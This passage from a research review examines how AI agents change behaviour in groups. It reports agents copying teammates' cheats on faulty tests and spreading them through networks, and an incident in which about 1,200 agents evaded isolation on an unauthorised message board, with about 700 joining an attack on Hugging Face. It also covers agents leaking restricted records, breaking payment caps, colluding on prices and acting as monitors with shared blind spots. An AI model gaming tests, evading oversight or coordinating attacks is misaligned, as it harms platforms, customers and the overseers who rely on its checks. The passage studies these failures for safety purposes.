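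Seeing a teammate's cheat did have a large effect. The 94% alone doesn't establish this, because it comes from live teams, where a problem that tempted one agent probably tempted the others as well. Planted records avoid this confound because the experimenter sets the number of cheats. With one accepted cheat in the record instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

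Most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic check had marked it as rejected. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw this code cheated. The next agent can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

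The habit also carried over to a new problem, but only within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share was 12% in that later round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

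A separate experiment showed that agents can also start cheating without an example to copy. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none in equally small teams with an empty record. Unlike a change in weights, the change in behaviour was easy to undo. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### The Hugging Face incident

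METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case that nobody had planned as an experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive appeared to be learning how the test was scored.

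Besides copying each other, the agents divided up work, gave each other assignments, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that together they achieved some things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were already active on the board joined the attack.

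The incident is strong evidence that interaction can turn individual misbehaviour into a large joint project, but weak evidence about distributional shift. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so we can't compare them with similar agents that remained isolated. Many had also started looking for ways to cheat before they found any other agents, often because their task was impossible.

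The agents' behaviour in July may have been familiar to them from training and a surprise only to the people running the test. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### The same models alone and together

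Ma and colleagues tested ten models from seven companies in five simulated office workflows. In one workflow, several customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to an individual limit, while a company-wide cap applied to the total paid to the customer. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. Under stronger pressure to perform, the agents made larger payments and checked the customer's payment history less often.

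In another workflow, one agent passed a person's question to a specialist agent that had access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone without permission to see it. The specialist could have asked what that person was allowed to see, but it never did. A test of one agent at a time could easily miss both problems, because each payment or answer may look acceptable by itself.

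The contract-review workflow comes closest to a direct comparison of models working alone and together. Ma and colleagues first tested how well each model reviewed contracts alone. In the full workflow, other agents chose who would review the contract, and in 149 of 240 runs they bypassed a capable reviewer that had the relevant policy documents. Bypassing that reviewer was associated with lower detection of the decisive clause.

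The researchers then repaired the workflows without changing the models. For example, they passed the asker's permissions along with the question. In 100 new runs with one set of models, the targeted failures occurred only three times. Much of the trouble therefore came from what the agents could see and what the system let them do.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied 800 agents based on one model, Llama 3.3 70B, first alone and then in pairs. The agents chose among nine places to look for food, where larger rewards came with a higher risk from a predator. In the paired rounds, each agent chose a place, the pair went to the midpoint between the two, and they shared the result equally. The cautious agents became bolder and the bold ones more cautious, as people had in an earlier experiment.

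People and agents reached the average result differently. People moved further when they were far from their partner's choice, and responded to their partner's last move. The agents responded only weakly to the distance, and Okada and colleagues detected no response to the last move. A simulator that matched only the average compromise could therefore mispredict what an agent does when its partner suddenly changes course.

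The study tested only one older model, whose attitudes to risk came from assigned personas. Pairing the agents also changed the game. The experimenters doubled the rewards and losses before dividing them, and each agent's choice moved the pair only half as far as it would have moved the agent alone. Some of the change in behavior may have been a response to these rules.

### Why behaviour changes in a group

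Suppose the purchasing agent never reveals its €110 price limit in tests, but reveals it after deployment in a chat with other buyers' agents. One possible cause is that the agent handles an unfamiliar input badly, because its training never included a request from a fellow buyer. Another is that its incentives changed, since buyers that pool their limits might get a bulk discount. A third is that the agent was always disposed to tell anyone who asked politely, but no test included a polite request.

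Each cause needs a different remedy. Developers could add messages from other buyers to the training data, change what the agent gains by sharing, or test the lone agent more widely and retrain it. To find out which cause is responsible, they could replay the group's messages to a single copy of the agent. If the copy reveals the limit again, live co-players were not necessary for the failure. They could then remove the prospect of a discount while keeping the messages the same.

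Unfamiliar inputs are harder to separate from a missed disposition, because a disposition is a tendency to respond to certain inputs in a certain way. The difference is whether training taught the response or left it to chance, which outsiders can rarely check because developers keep most training data private. This difference matters for the argument about distributional shift because unfamiliar inputs are a shift by definition, as are new incentives if training did not include them. A test that is too narrow can miss a disposition even when there is no shift.

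Vaid's results suggest a disposition to cheat that ordinary solo tests missed. The planted records did not come from live teammates, so text alone was enough to produce the cheating, and a single sentence about acceptance raised the rate among lone agents to 44%. A solo test that included the right text would have found much of the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same kind of record and did not cheat, so the behavior depends heavily on the model.

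Vaid mainly interprets the accepted label as permission, which is close to a change in incentives. This interpretation fits the drop in copying after an audit reversed the acceptance, but it does not fully explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Vaid also considers the simpler possibility that agents learned a working method from the record.

Incentives are the most natural explanation for the pricing agents' behaviour. A seller that will meet the same rival again can earn more if both keep their prices high, and Fish and colleagues had told the agents to maximise long-run profit. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation, because language models' training text includes textbook accounts of competition between a few sellers. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents were trying to cheat before they made contact with each other, and contact gave them a reason to combine their efforts.

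None of these cases shows that unfamiliar inputs were the main cause. A more direct experiment would train models that differ only in how much experience they have with other agents, then place them in the same group.

### Do shared base models make co-players familiar?

Many companies build their agents on the same few base models, which could make the purchasing agent's task easier. Its developers could buy access to each model and test against it, so fewer sellers would be unfamiliar. AI players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma tend to name tit-for-tat about half the time, which also suggests that the list of strategies is fairly short. METR also noticed that agents on the message board often seemed to understand messages that gave too little context, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

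But even a familiar model can behave unexpectedly. The pricing experiments show that instructions, memory and the rival's behaviour can change the result while the model stays the same. In the Concordia contest, every team used the same small model, and the average agent still did poorly with new co-players.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous orders. All three would miss the same order only 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they shared every blind spot, in which case the second and third reviewers would add nothing. Bisconti and colleagues raise this concern about AI systems that supervise similar systems. METR was in this position when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the incident, because copies of that model had taken part. METR found that the model often adopted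 the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, though their similarity may not have been the reason.

Similarity between pricing agents can also help sellers keep prices high. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) paired pricing agents that differed in one respect at a time. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Pair of sellers | Price above the competitive level |
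|---|---|
| Two matched, patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A language model and a simpler algorithm that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a simpler algorithm that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues found that most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices also fell as the number of sellers grew, from 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents to 11% with four and 3% with five. These results suggest that buyers benefit when sellers differ in their goals, information or learning method.

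Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. In four of the five workflows tested by Ma and colleagues, the main failure occurred with all ten models. Still, no model was the safest in every workflow, and good performance in one workflow was a weak predictor of performance in the others, so a mixed group might catch some errors that a uniform one would miss. Using the same model for every agent can also spread good behaviour. If every coding agent in a team had responded to the faulty test as Claude Opus 5.5 did, no agent would have had a cheat to copy.

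Shared base models make ordinary encounters easier to prepare for and rare failures more serious. The purchasing agent's developers could test it thoroughly against the three models that most sellers use. But when a provider updates one of those models, a third of the market might change its behaviour on the same day. If sellers had built their agents independently, the changes would arrive one at a time, and the buyer could keep trading with familiar sellers while its developers caught up.
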